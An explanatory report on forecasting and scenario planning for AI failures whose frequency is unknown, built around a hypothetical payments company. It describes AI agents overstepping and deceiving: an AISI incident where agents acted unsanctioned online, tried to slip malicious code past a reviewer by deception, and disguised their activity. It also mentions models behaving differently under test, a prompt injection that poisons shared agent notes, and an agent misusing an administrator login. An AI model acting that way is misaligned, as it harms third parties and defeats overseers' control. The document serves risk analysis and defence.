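# Scenario planning and forecasting for AI strategy when the frequency of serious events is unknown

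## What it means not to know how often a risk occurs

Organisations use scenario planning and forecasting to prepare for events they cannot predict with confidence. Armed forces, governments and oil companies have used these methods for decades. Organisations that train or use advanced AI now have a similar problem. They must decide how much to spend on safeguards, when to release a system and when to stop, all without knowing how often a serious failure will happen.

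A forecast is a stated probability for an outcome that someone can later check, such as a 10 per cent chance that an AI system costs some bank more than $40m before the end of 2027. A scenario describes how events could unfold. Planners use it to test a plan, and its writer does not claim that it will come true. Any detailed scenario is unlikely, because every detail in it would have to happen, so it makes little sense to mark a scenario wrong when events take another course. A forecaster who gives 10 per cent to each of a hundred outcomes, however, has made a mistake if forty of them happen.

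### Where the methods came from

Most accounts trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who worked for the US military in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn described the future in stories written as if by people living in it, which he called scenarios. Gaston Berger developed a similar practice in France at about the same time, but his scenarios described futures worth aiming for. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell from 1971, to change how managers saw the outside world before they settled on a strategy. Corporate planners had often worked from a single expected future, typically a trend line extended by the accounts department, and the oil shock of 1973 made many of their plans obsolete. Other large firms then took up scenarios.

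Future-perfect thinking has a separate origin in sociology. In *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932), the Austrian philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schutz argued that people plan an action by picturing it as already complete, in the tense of "I shall have done it", and then working out the steps. The American organisational psychologist Karl Weick brought the idea into management research in the 1979 edition of *The Social Psychology of Organizing*. Weick argued that people make sense of events mostly by looking back at them, so they can explain an event more fully if they treat it as finished. In a future-perfect exercise, participants therefore take a future outcome as fact and ask how it came about. In a premortem the outcome is the failure of their own plan, and in backcasting it is a future they want. Kahn's stories already did this in part, because they were told from inside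 the future.

### Frequency and severity

Frequency is how often an event happens, per year or per use of a system. Severity is how large the loss is when it does happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, start from a simple model that insurers use to combine the two:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, Z_i is the loss from the i-th event, and X(t) is the total loss. In the simplest version, events arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), and the size of a loss doesn't depend on the number of events. The average loss per year is then the frequency multiplied by the average severity.

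That average doesn't show how large each loss is. Forty losses of $1m a year and one loss of $40m a year have the same average, but a company can switch the system off after the third $1m loss, whereas it would take the $40m loss all at once.

A planner can also get the frequency of a risk roughly right but badly misjudge its severity, as Britain did before COVID-19. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report on British emergency planning, the government gave pandemic influenza and "emerging infectious diseases" the same likelihood score, four out of five, in its 2017 public register of risks. It allowed for between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths from influenza, but no more than 100 from emerging diseases, a group that included new coronaviruses.

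### Seen, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that have already happened, those that somebody has imagined but that have not yet happened, and those that nobody has imagined. The 2025 blackout across Spain and Portugal belongs to the first group, and British planners have used lessons from it in their own scenario for a national power cut, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). An analyst can estimate a frequency from a handful of such events, but only roughly.

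An event that people have only imagined has no past occurrences to count. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta that scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, the wind and the area of contamination. No such attack has happened there, but an insurer can still estimate much of the severity because it knows which buildings and workers it covers inside that area. It is much harder to estimate how often to expect such an attack.

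Nobody can give a current example of an unimagined event, but past plans show what planners missed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that British preparations for an influenza pandemic did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which became a defining feature of COVID-19. Some specialist had surely thought of it, so "unimagined" is best read as meaning that a particular group of planners had not. The event stops being unimagined for them once somebody writes it into their scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues call the opposite habit, inferring future risks only from past experience, the Lucretius problem.

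In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. As Carpenter and colleagues read Knight, uncertainty still comes with a list of the possible events, and only the probabilities are missing. The Atlanta bomb fits this description. For an event that is missing from the list, Carpenter and colleagues borrow the term "radical uncertainty" from John Kay and Mervyn King. Probabilities divide a total of 1 among events that someone can describe and tell apart, so when the list is incomplete, nobody knows how much of the total to hold back for the missing events.

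Some theorists would reject Knight's distinction. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, for example, defended the subjective view, in which a probability is a degree of belief and a person can have one about any event they can describe. The objection is fair, but in practice two careful people can still hold beliefs that differ by a factor of a hundred, with no record of past events to bring them closer. Planners use the broader term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the list of possible outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough to qualify, and Mengesha and colleagues note that experts differ by orders of magnitude on when advanced AI will arrive.

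### Why the frequency of AI failures is hard to pin down

A hypothetical payments company is about to give AI agents access to its live systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating software itself, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The company is a deployer, meaning it uses a model trained by another organisation, the developer. It has run the agents 1,000 times in trials with no serious failure. It plans 200,000 runs a year and expects to gain $10m a year from them. One serious failure would cost it $40m. It can also pay $2m a year for a safeguard that halves the frequency of serious failures.

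The company has a figure for everything except the frequency. If one run in 20,000 ends in a serious failure, the company would average ten failures a year and lose $400m annually. If the rate is one in 10 million, it would average one failure every fifty years, at an average cost of $0.8m a year. The trials barely help the company tell which rate is correct, because even at the higher rate, 1,000 runs would pass without a serious failure about 95% of the time.

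Older fields got their frequencies from long records. Carpenter and colleagues use drug safety as their comparison. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can detect it with a laboratory test, so the open question is how often a given dose causes it. Even so, medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count such cases. Legal duties to report serious AI incidents are very recent. Mengesha and colleagues date California's to January 2026, and New York's applies only from January 2027. While reporting is patchy, a low count can mean few failures or few reports, because a company may settle a failure quietly or never notice it. The count can also rise when the systems have not changed, because people report more after a scandal.

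The simple insurance model assumes a constant rate, an assumption that no longer holds once a developer releases a new AI model. The payments company's 1,000 trials were of the old model. The new one may well be safer, but those trials cannot establish that. Tests of dangerous abilities also become outdated when models change. In a 2024 RAND study, teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their ability to produce a viable plan. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have converged on something deadlier. The study also covered only the models of that time, which developers have since replaced.

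As use grows, a rare failure happens more often even if the model doesn't change. At 1,000 runs a year, a failure that affects one run in 20,000 happens about once in twenty years, so a manager might never see it. At 200,000 runs, it happens about ten times a year. The rate per run is likely to change too, because more use brings new kinds of task. Toby Shevlane and colleagues, in a passage that Carpenter and colleagues quote, warned that users might find applications or ways of prompting a model that its developer could not foresee before release.

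Trials also differ from live work in that staff choose the tasks and watch the results, and outside attackers have little reason to target a trial. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently. The clean record would then reveal little about live use, and more trials of the same kind would make the company more confident without telling it much more about the risk.

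### What ranking by likelihood does with such risks

Many organisations score each risk on a long list for likelihood and impact, then focus on the highest scores. The British government does this in its National Security Risk Assessment. The latest public version is the *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026. For each risk, a department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then estimate the likelihood of that scenario, so a scenario written for planning becomes something close to a forecast.

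The assessment used to look two years ahead for every risk. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil contingencies, defended this to the House of Lords committee by arguing that uncertainty grows with the horizon. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the same committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer", and the committee sided with the critics. The 2023 register extended the horizon to five years for non-malicious risks, a change welcomed by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the 2026 guide keeps that rule. Malicious risks stay at two years because, according to the UK government, such threats can change much more quickly. AI accidents could change just as quickly, but they would fall under the five-year horizon because they are non-malicious.

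The government's method also set a minimum probability for including a risk. According to an undated extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), there generally had to be evidence that the risk had at least a 1 in 100,000 probability of occurring in the next year. (The extract also prints this figure as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.) An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. The minimum may have changed since the extract was written, as the time horizon has.

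Mengesha and colleagues argue that these cut-offs exclude the very risks that advanced AI poses. They overstate the case a little. They give the two-year horizon as current for all risks, and the route for attacks could include a criminal group with a capable model even if nobody can put a probability on it. The likelihood floor is also low, and they cite forecasts that place some AI risks well above it. The problem is the demand for evidence. Under the older method, officials could leave a risk out because its likelihood was below the floor or because there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Both kinds of risk went onto a list for future review, so an event that nobody had seen ended up on the same list as events that officials had good reason to think almost impossible.

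AI also falls outside the main ranking for a different reason. The UK government (2025) says the assessment covers the most serious acute risks, meaning sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow and continuing pressure, and assesses it by a separate method, although departments must show how AI could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include scenarios of lost control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) pointed to AI's listing as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the science department.

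Even for risks that get a score, the House of Lords committee found that the uncertainty in the likelihood can span at least a factor of ten. That was one full point on the five-point scale used at the time. Each step on the 2026 scale is about a factor of five, so the same uncertainty now covers more than one step.

Suppose the payments company used the government's current scale for accidents, which runs from 1 to 5. A likelihood above 25 per cent over five years scores 5, and one between 5 and 25 per cent scores 4. If one run in 20,000 fails, a failure within five years is practically certain, so the risk scores 5. If one in 10 million fails, the chance is about 10 per cent, so the risk scores 4. The scores differ by only one point, but the average loss would be $400m a year in the first case and $0.8m in the second. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the company could not tell which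 score to enter.

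## Estimating a frequency from few events or none

The payments company's 1,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, but they rule out the highest ones. A short calculation gives the upper limit.

### No failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose every run has the same probability p of a serious failure, and no run affects another. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows, so a statistician can look for the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

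$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no event, the upper limit at 95% confidence on the event's rate is 3/n. For the company's 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.3% per run, or 600 serious failures a year once it makes 200,000 runs a year.

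The figure of 600 failures is the top of the range that the trials leave open, not a prediction, and the bottom of the range is zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean record of this length would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. A more cautious company could use 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 and raises the limit to about 920 failures a year.

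To lower the limit to one failure a year, the company would need 600,000 runs without a failure, or three years of use at the planned volume. If one run failed, it would need about 950,000 runs in total.

Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell them to use the rule of three when such an effect turns up after the drug goes on sale, and advise against estimating its frequency from the reports. The rule can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is, because its estimate depends on the size of the trial.

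The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A misdirected payment might come to light only when a customer complains six weeks later. If staff stopped checking each run after a day, some of the 1,000 runs the company counted as clean may have been failures.

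### What the company believed beforehand

Managers usually want a single best estimate as well as an upper limit. Bayesian statistics can supply one, but it needs a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible failure rates before anyone looks at the trials. A convenient family of priors works as if the company had already seen a failures and b successes. After n real runs with s failures, the average estimate of the failure rate is

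$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

With no failures, s is zero and the top of the fraction comes entirely from the prior. The uniform prior (a = b = 1), which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the 18th century, treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This prior gives an estimate of 1/1,002, or about 200 failures a year. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), which many statisticians prefer as a neutral choice, gives about 100. Both priors start from an average failure rate of 50%, which nobody at the company believes. An engineer might instead start from a prior equivalent to having seen one failure in a million runs.

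| Prior | Expected failures a year before the trials | After 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100,000 | about 200 |
| Jeffreys | 100,000 | about 100 |
| Engineer's (one in a million) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trials greatly lowered the two neutral estimates but did not change the engineer's. At $40m a failure, the estimates in the last column range from $8m to $8bn a year. The disagreement affects the decision about the safeguard only if the break-even frequency, above which the safeguard is worth its cost, falls between the estimated frequencies.

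The engineer's belief may be the most sensible of the three, but it needs its own evidence, such as the record of a similar system. If there is no such record, the belief has to rest on expert judgement. Either way, the company should write down the prior next to the estimate. Otherwise, readers may mistake "about 0.2 failures a year, after 1,000 clean trials" for a finding from the trials.

### Ten runs out of 122

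Once some events have happened, the choice of prior matters much less, but other problems arise. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had misbehaved during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the evaluation 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst of these, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the person reviewing the code. The reviewer refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

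Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. A uniform prior gives 8.9% and the Jeffreys prior 8.5%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. The interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the 122 runs were independent draws from one process.

AISI's 122 runs covered seven models, which went wrong at different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and nine of the ten that went wrong, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one bad run in 35, or about 3%. The other five models had none in 44, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The overall rate of 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

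The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted as part of a single sustained line of activity. If, hypothetically, eight of the nine bad Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what the first had left behind, then without those eight Mythos 5 would have one bad run in 35, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

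Ordinary use differs from the test in ways that probably lower the rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

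There is also a selection effect. AISI examined this evaluation because a security alarm went off during it, so a rate taken from it alone will tend to be too high for evaluations in general. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, so they cannot yet be counted as having none.

The payments company can't estimate how often it will lose $40m by applying the 8.2% to its own 200,000 runs a year, which would give 16,400 bad runs. Even if the conditions matched, AISI counted unsanctioned actions, and most of those would not cost anyone $40m. The company would do better to recreate the test conditions and measure its own agents' rate. It could give them a task with no permitted solution, in a copy of its systems with no outside connection, and count how often they break the rules.

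### From a small test to a large deployment

A trial that ends without a failure doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to recover some of that information. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested their method on its models.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the share of harmful answers the request's elicitation probability. If a deployment handles n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

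$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The method therefore estimates how dangerous the worst request in 100,000 will be from a test of perhaps 1,000. It converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

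$$\psi_{\text{worst in }n}\approx c+k\ln n$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst request in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in a thousand (10⁻³). The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If the line holds, it keeps halving, so the worst request in 10,000 would produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time (10^−1.5), and the worst in 100,000 about 18% of the time (10^−0.75). A test that tried each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but trying each of 100,000 once would more likely than not produce at least one.

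To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large pools of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small part of each pool and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. But across all the sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. The difference in underestimates probably matters more for safety, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

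The results depend on the test and deployment requests coming from the same source, as they did in the experiments. Real attackers, however, change their approach when one fails. The deployments were also simulated and at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the models were from 2024. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of requests but did not test that.

The payments company wants to go from 1,000 runs to 200,000, which is within the range Jones and colleagues tried, but it would have trouble measuring the probabilities. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read off the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence. An agent can mishandle a payment in many ways over a long task, so the company would have to repeat each trial and count the failures. In a smaller experiment of that kind, Jones and colleagues sampled up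 to 500 answers per request. If the company's riskiest task fails once in 10,000 attempts, 500 repeats would probably show no failures, and the company would have no line to extend.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation accidents are so rare that the industry has had to find other sources of evidence. If the accident rate in some airspace worsened from one in three million flights to one in two million, detecting the change reliably from the count would take roughly 90 million flights and about 45 accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that an industry will seldom learn anything if it learns only from rare events, and it recommends treating a single incident as a detailed story rather than as one data point.

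*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways an organisation can learn when it has little experience to draw on. It can examine the few events it has had more closely, or it can simulate experience it has not had. Near misses are useful for both. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines for intensive care, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that does no harm but could have done. Investigators can ask what prevented the harm, and then what would have happened if that had failed.

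The AISI incident is better suited to this kind of reading than to estimating a percentage. AISI's security team had general monitoring, which raised the alarm after the event, but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. A human reviewer then stopped the malicious code. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and it did not need to estimate the frequency of such incidents to decide on these measures.

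Near misses can also improve an estimate of frequency if the company can split the failure into steps. Suppose that in four of its 1,000 trials an agent tried to pay the wrong account and an automatic check blocked the payment. That is 0.4% of runs, or about 800 attempts a year at full volume. Suppose staff then feed the check 10,000 deliberately wrong payments and it blocks them all. The check then misses at most about 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three, so the rough upper limit on wrong payments that get through is 800 × 0.0003, or 0.24 a year. Even if the true rate of attempts is 1%, near the top of the range that four in 1,000 allows, the limit is 0.6 a year, compared with 600 from the 1,000 clean runs alone.

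This gain covers only failures that take this route, and it depends on the check working as well against the agent as it did against the staff's examples. That assumption fails if the agent disguises a payment to get it past the check. Disguise is a realistic worry because the AISI agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged its code.

A fixed ratio between near misses and accidents is a poor substitute for testing the check. H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, proposed that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People came to treat this ratio as a law, although it was only an estimate, as the Indian guidelines note. Applying it to the company's 800 attempts a year would give between two and three serious failures, however good or bad the check was.

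There is some evidence that studying incidents makes an industry safer. Haunschild and Sullivan's *Learning From Complexity* examined accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past errors had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied causes pushed airlines to look for deeper explanations than pilot error. An AI company that blames every near miss on a badly written prompt may be making the same mistake as an airline that always blames the pilot. The study was observational, though, and March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe are not guaranteed to produce valid knowledge. Two careful managers can disagree about whether a blocked payment shows that the check works or that the company was lucky.

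### When the safety argument may be wrong

For some risks there are no failures or near misses to study, and the estimate comes from an argument. A developer might reason, for example, that its model lacks the skills to cause a certain disaster, and put the chance at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs also has to allow for a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

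$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the developer's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong. The first term is then just under one in a million, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

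A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. A long argument also has many steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider in the United States took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a planet-destroying accident was below two in a billion a year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Other researchers did find a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

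The error can be in the calculation, in the model of the particular case or in the underlying theory. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. A safety argument for an AI model could fail in the same way if the developer tested the AI model alone and customers then connected it to tools that supplied a skill it lacked.

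When a stated probability is middling, a flaw could as easily mean that the risk is lower than stated as higher, but an estimate of one in a million has far more room to rise than to fall. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below that for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

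The 1% is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know how likely a disaster is if the argument against it fails. Had the example used 0.01% instead, the correction would have raised the risk by only a tenth. The formula therefore can't give an accurate probability, but it shows which assumptions a very low one depends on. The correction also matters mainly when the stakes are enormous. Raising the risk from one in a million to eleven in a million adds $400 to the expected cost of a $40m loss, but it adds 10,000 expected deaths if the disaster would kill a billion people.

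Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The correction then almost disappears, even with the 1%. But if a developer's safety case and an outside audit rely on the same test results, their errors are related, and the two would mostly count as one argument.

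## Choosing and writing the scenarios

Someone has to describe an event before anyone can estimate how often it happens. The payments company could count its agents' attempts to pay the wrong account because someone had already thought of that possibility. Scenarios supply such descriptions, and they also let the company test its plan against events it cannot count.

Kees van der Heijden, in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, compares scenario planning to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. The strategy is the model, and each scenario is a condition it has to fly in, such as take-off or a crosswind. Engineers test the model in a bad crosswind even though most flights never meet one. An organisation should write its own scenarios, because conditions chosen for someone else's aircraft are seldom the right test. The scenarios must also be practical, and few organisations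 would plan around a worldwide nuclear war, even though one is possible.

### From the decision to the dimensions

Choosing scenarios starts with the decision they are meant to inform. The payments company must decide whether to give its agents access to live systems and whether to pay for the safeguard. If it would launch in February 2027 and review the decision at the end of that year, its scenarios need to run only to December 2027, and a scenario about the labour market in 2035 would not help it choose.

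Next the company lists what could change the answer, and it can look for these things among its own assumptions. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues use the term "ghost scenario" for the future that a strategy takes for granted, often without anyone having written it down. At the payments company, managers may be assuming that agents will behave in live use as they did in the trials, that staff will notice any failure the same day, that no attacker will take an interest, and that the developer will keep the model available. Reversing any of these assumptions gives a possible scenario.

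Questions about the company's own results are less useful. Managers at Fazer, a Finnish food company, began by asking what they would do if sales volume fell by 10% or more. They found that such questions did not stretch their thinking, so they asked what might happen to their markets and raw materials instead. "What if we lose $40m?" has the same weakness, because it doesn't describe an event that anyone could try to prevent.

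The company then chooses the dimensions along which its scenarios must differ, and writes them down before it writes any scenario. Planners who skip this step tend to collect whatever worries them at the time. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had 15 National Planning Scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of them concerned terrorism. The government then used the set to work out what emergency services should be able to do. If planners give an ability one point for every scenario in which it helps, one useful only against terrorists can score 12, while one useful only in natural disasters can score at most three. Each scenario may have been sensible, but the mix was biased, and the bias lasted because the set from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of abilities long after the threats had changed.

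A set can also be too narrow within a single kind of risk. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case for each risk. Two yes-or-no questions would have widened the set: whether people can pass on the disease before they feel ill, and whether an existing drug works against it. The answers combine into four possible pandemics, including one that spreads before symptoms appear and has no drug treatment, as was true of COVID-19 at first. Some of the influenza planning carried over, so Mengesha and colleagues go too far when they say that preparing for the wrong pandemic made the response ineffective. But a plan that relies on isolating people with symptoms will work much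 less well in the two pandemics where people spread the disease before they feel ill.

### Two axes, eight combinations or one story

In the simplest design, planners pick two uncertainties, give each two extremes, and describe the four worlds in the resulting grid. A management team can sketch the grid in an afternoon and remember all four worlds a month later. However, the grid leaves out a lot, because it covers only one pair of uncertainties, and a team that starts with six has 15 possible pairs.

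Mengesha and colleagues use three yes-or-no dimensions and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person has to approve the decisive action. When several stories fit one combination, they choose the most severe. They apply the design to four classes of threat, which should give 32 scenarios, but the full matrix they describe has 28.

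This design makes planners write scenarios for combinations that nobody would have chosen. In a small pilot by the same team, scenarios within one class of threat differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, which suggests that the dimensions matter more than the labels. But the number of scenarios doubles with each new question, so a fourth would give 16 and a ninth 512. A yes-or-no answer is also a crude way to describe something like the pace of technical progress. The planners' choice of questions still introduces bias, although readers can now see it. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a different team would have drawn up a different set.

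Other planners write one detailed story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company as its systems take over more and more of its research, and then splits into two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, wrote a similar story, "What 2026 looks like", in 2021. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says it got early hints from that story about which factors to track in its own scenarios, such as the supply of computing power.

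The writer of a long story has to explain how each event leads to the next, so a weak link is easier to spot than in a one-line summary. However, a plan that works in one story may fail in another. Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a forecast, because detail tends to make a story feel more probable than it is.

The payments company can combine the last two designs. It can use three questions to choose its scenarios, so that it doesn't overlook any combination, and then write out the most useful ones in full.

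### Eight scenarios for the payments company

The company's three questions are whether a person intends the loss, whether a person approves it, and whether the money leaves in one payment or many. Each answer affects which precautions would help. All eight scenarios end in a loss of about $40m, so that they differ only in how the failure happens.

| No. | Does a person aim at the loss? | Does a person approve it? | One payment or many? | What happens |
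|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | One | A fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details. An agent prepares the payment and a manager approves it. |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Many | A gang files thousands of false refund claims. An agent describes them as routine and staff approve them in batches. |
| 3 | Yes | No | One | Instructions hidden in an email lead an agent to send a large settlement to a criminal's account. |
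| 4 | Yes | No | Many | A gang gets agents to accept false bank details for thousands of merchants. |
| 5 | No | Yes | One | An agent confuses two clients with similar names. The manager checks the amount but not the account. |
| 6 | No | Yes | Many | An agent proposes a faulty change to the exchange-rate settings. An engineer approves it, and a day's payments go out wrong. |
| 7 | No | No | One | An agent can't finish a task within the rules, so it uses an administrator's login to release a payment that staff had put on hold. |
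| 8 | No | No | Many | A payroll system responds slowly. An agent takes this for a failure and pays the same staff again and again. |

People who worry about AI agents usually think first of attackers, or of agents acting alone. Scenario 6 involves neither, so the company would probably not have written it without the grid, but it matters for choosing precautions. Limiting the size of any one payment could stop the four scenarios with a single large payment. Requiring a person to approve every payment could also stop scenarios 4 and 8. Neither precaution would stop scenarios 2 and 6, because the payments are small and a person approves them.

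The first question needs a careful definition. In scenario 7 the agent deliberately breaks a rule, and in the AISI incident the agents deceived people, so team members might disagree on whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The company could settle this by counting only people and noting that beside the question. It would then put an agent that schemes on its own initiative under "no", along with honest mistakes. If the managers think scheming and mistakes call for different precautions, they need a fourth question.

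A company without time to develop all eight scenarios can start with numbers 1, 4, 6 and 7. Together they cover every possible pair of answers, such as an attack that a person approves or an accident made up of many payments. Statisticians use the same method to cut the number of runs in an experiment. The company will miss any problem that depends on one of the omitted sets of three answers, such as an attack through many payments that somebody approves.

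### One scenario written out

A one-line summary is enough to choose a scenario, but to test a plan the company needs dates, people, actions, and the points at which someone could have stopped the chain of events. The version of scenario 4 below includes these details and assumes the company launched without the safeguard.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
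| 1 February | Agents begin handling payments to merchants. Staff approve any payment above $10,000. | A daily limit on the total sent to newly changed accounts |
| 12 April | A gang opens a merchant account and uploads a document containing hidden instructions. | Software that removes hidden text before an agent reads a file |
| 17 May | An agent reads the document while answering a query. It adds a note to a file that all the agents use, stating that certain changes of bank details are already verified. | A rule that agents cannot edit shared instructions |
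| 28 May, Friday evening | Using stolen logins, the gang changes the bank details of 16,000 merchants. The agents find the note and accept the changes. | A two-day delay and a message to each merchant |
| 29 to 31 May, a holiday weekend | In 40 runs, agents send 16,000 payments averaging $2,500. The automatic check compares each one with the account on file and finds a match. | An alarm on the number of changed accounts, with someone on duty to answer it |
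| 1 June | Merchants complain and staff switch the agents off. The gang has already moved nearly all of the $40m. | Nothing that would recover most of the money |

The chain reveals a weakness that the trials could not. The automatic check may well block every payment to an account that differs from the one on file, but in this story the gang has changed the account on file, so the check would not block a payment to the gang.

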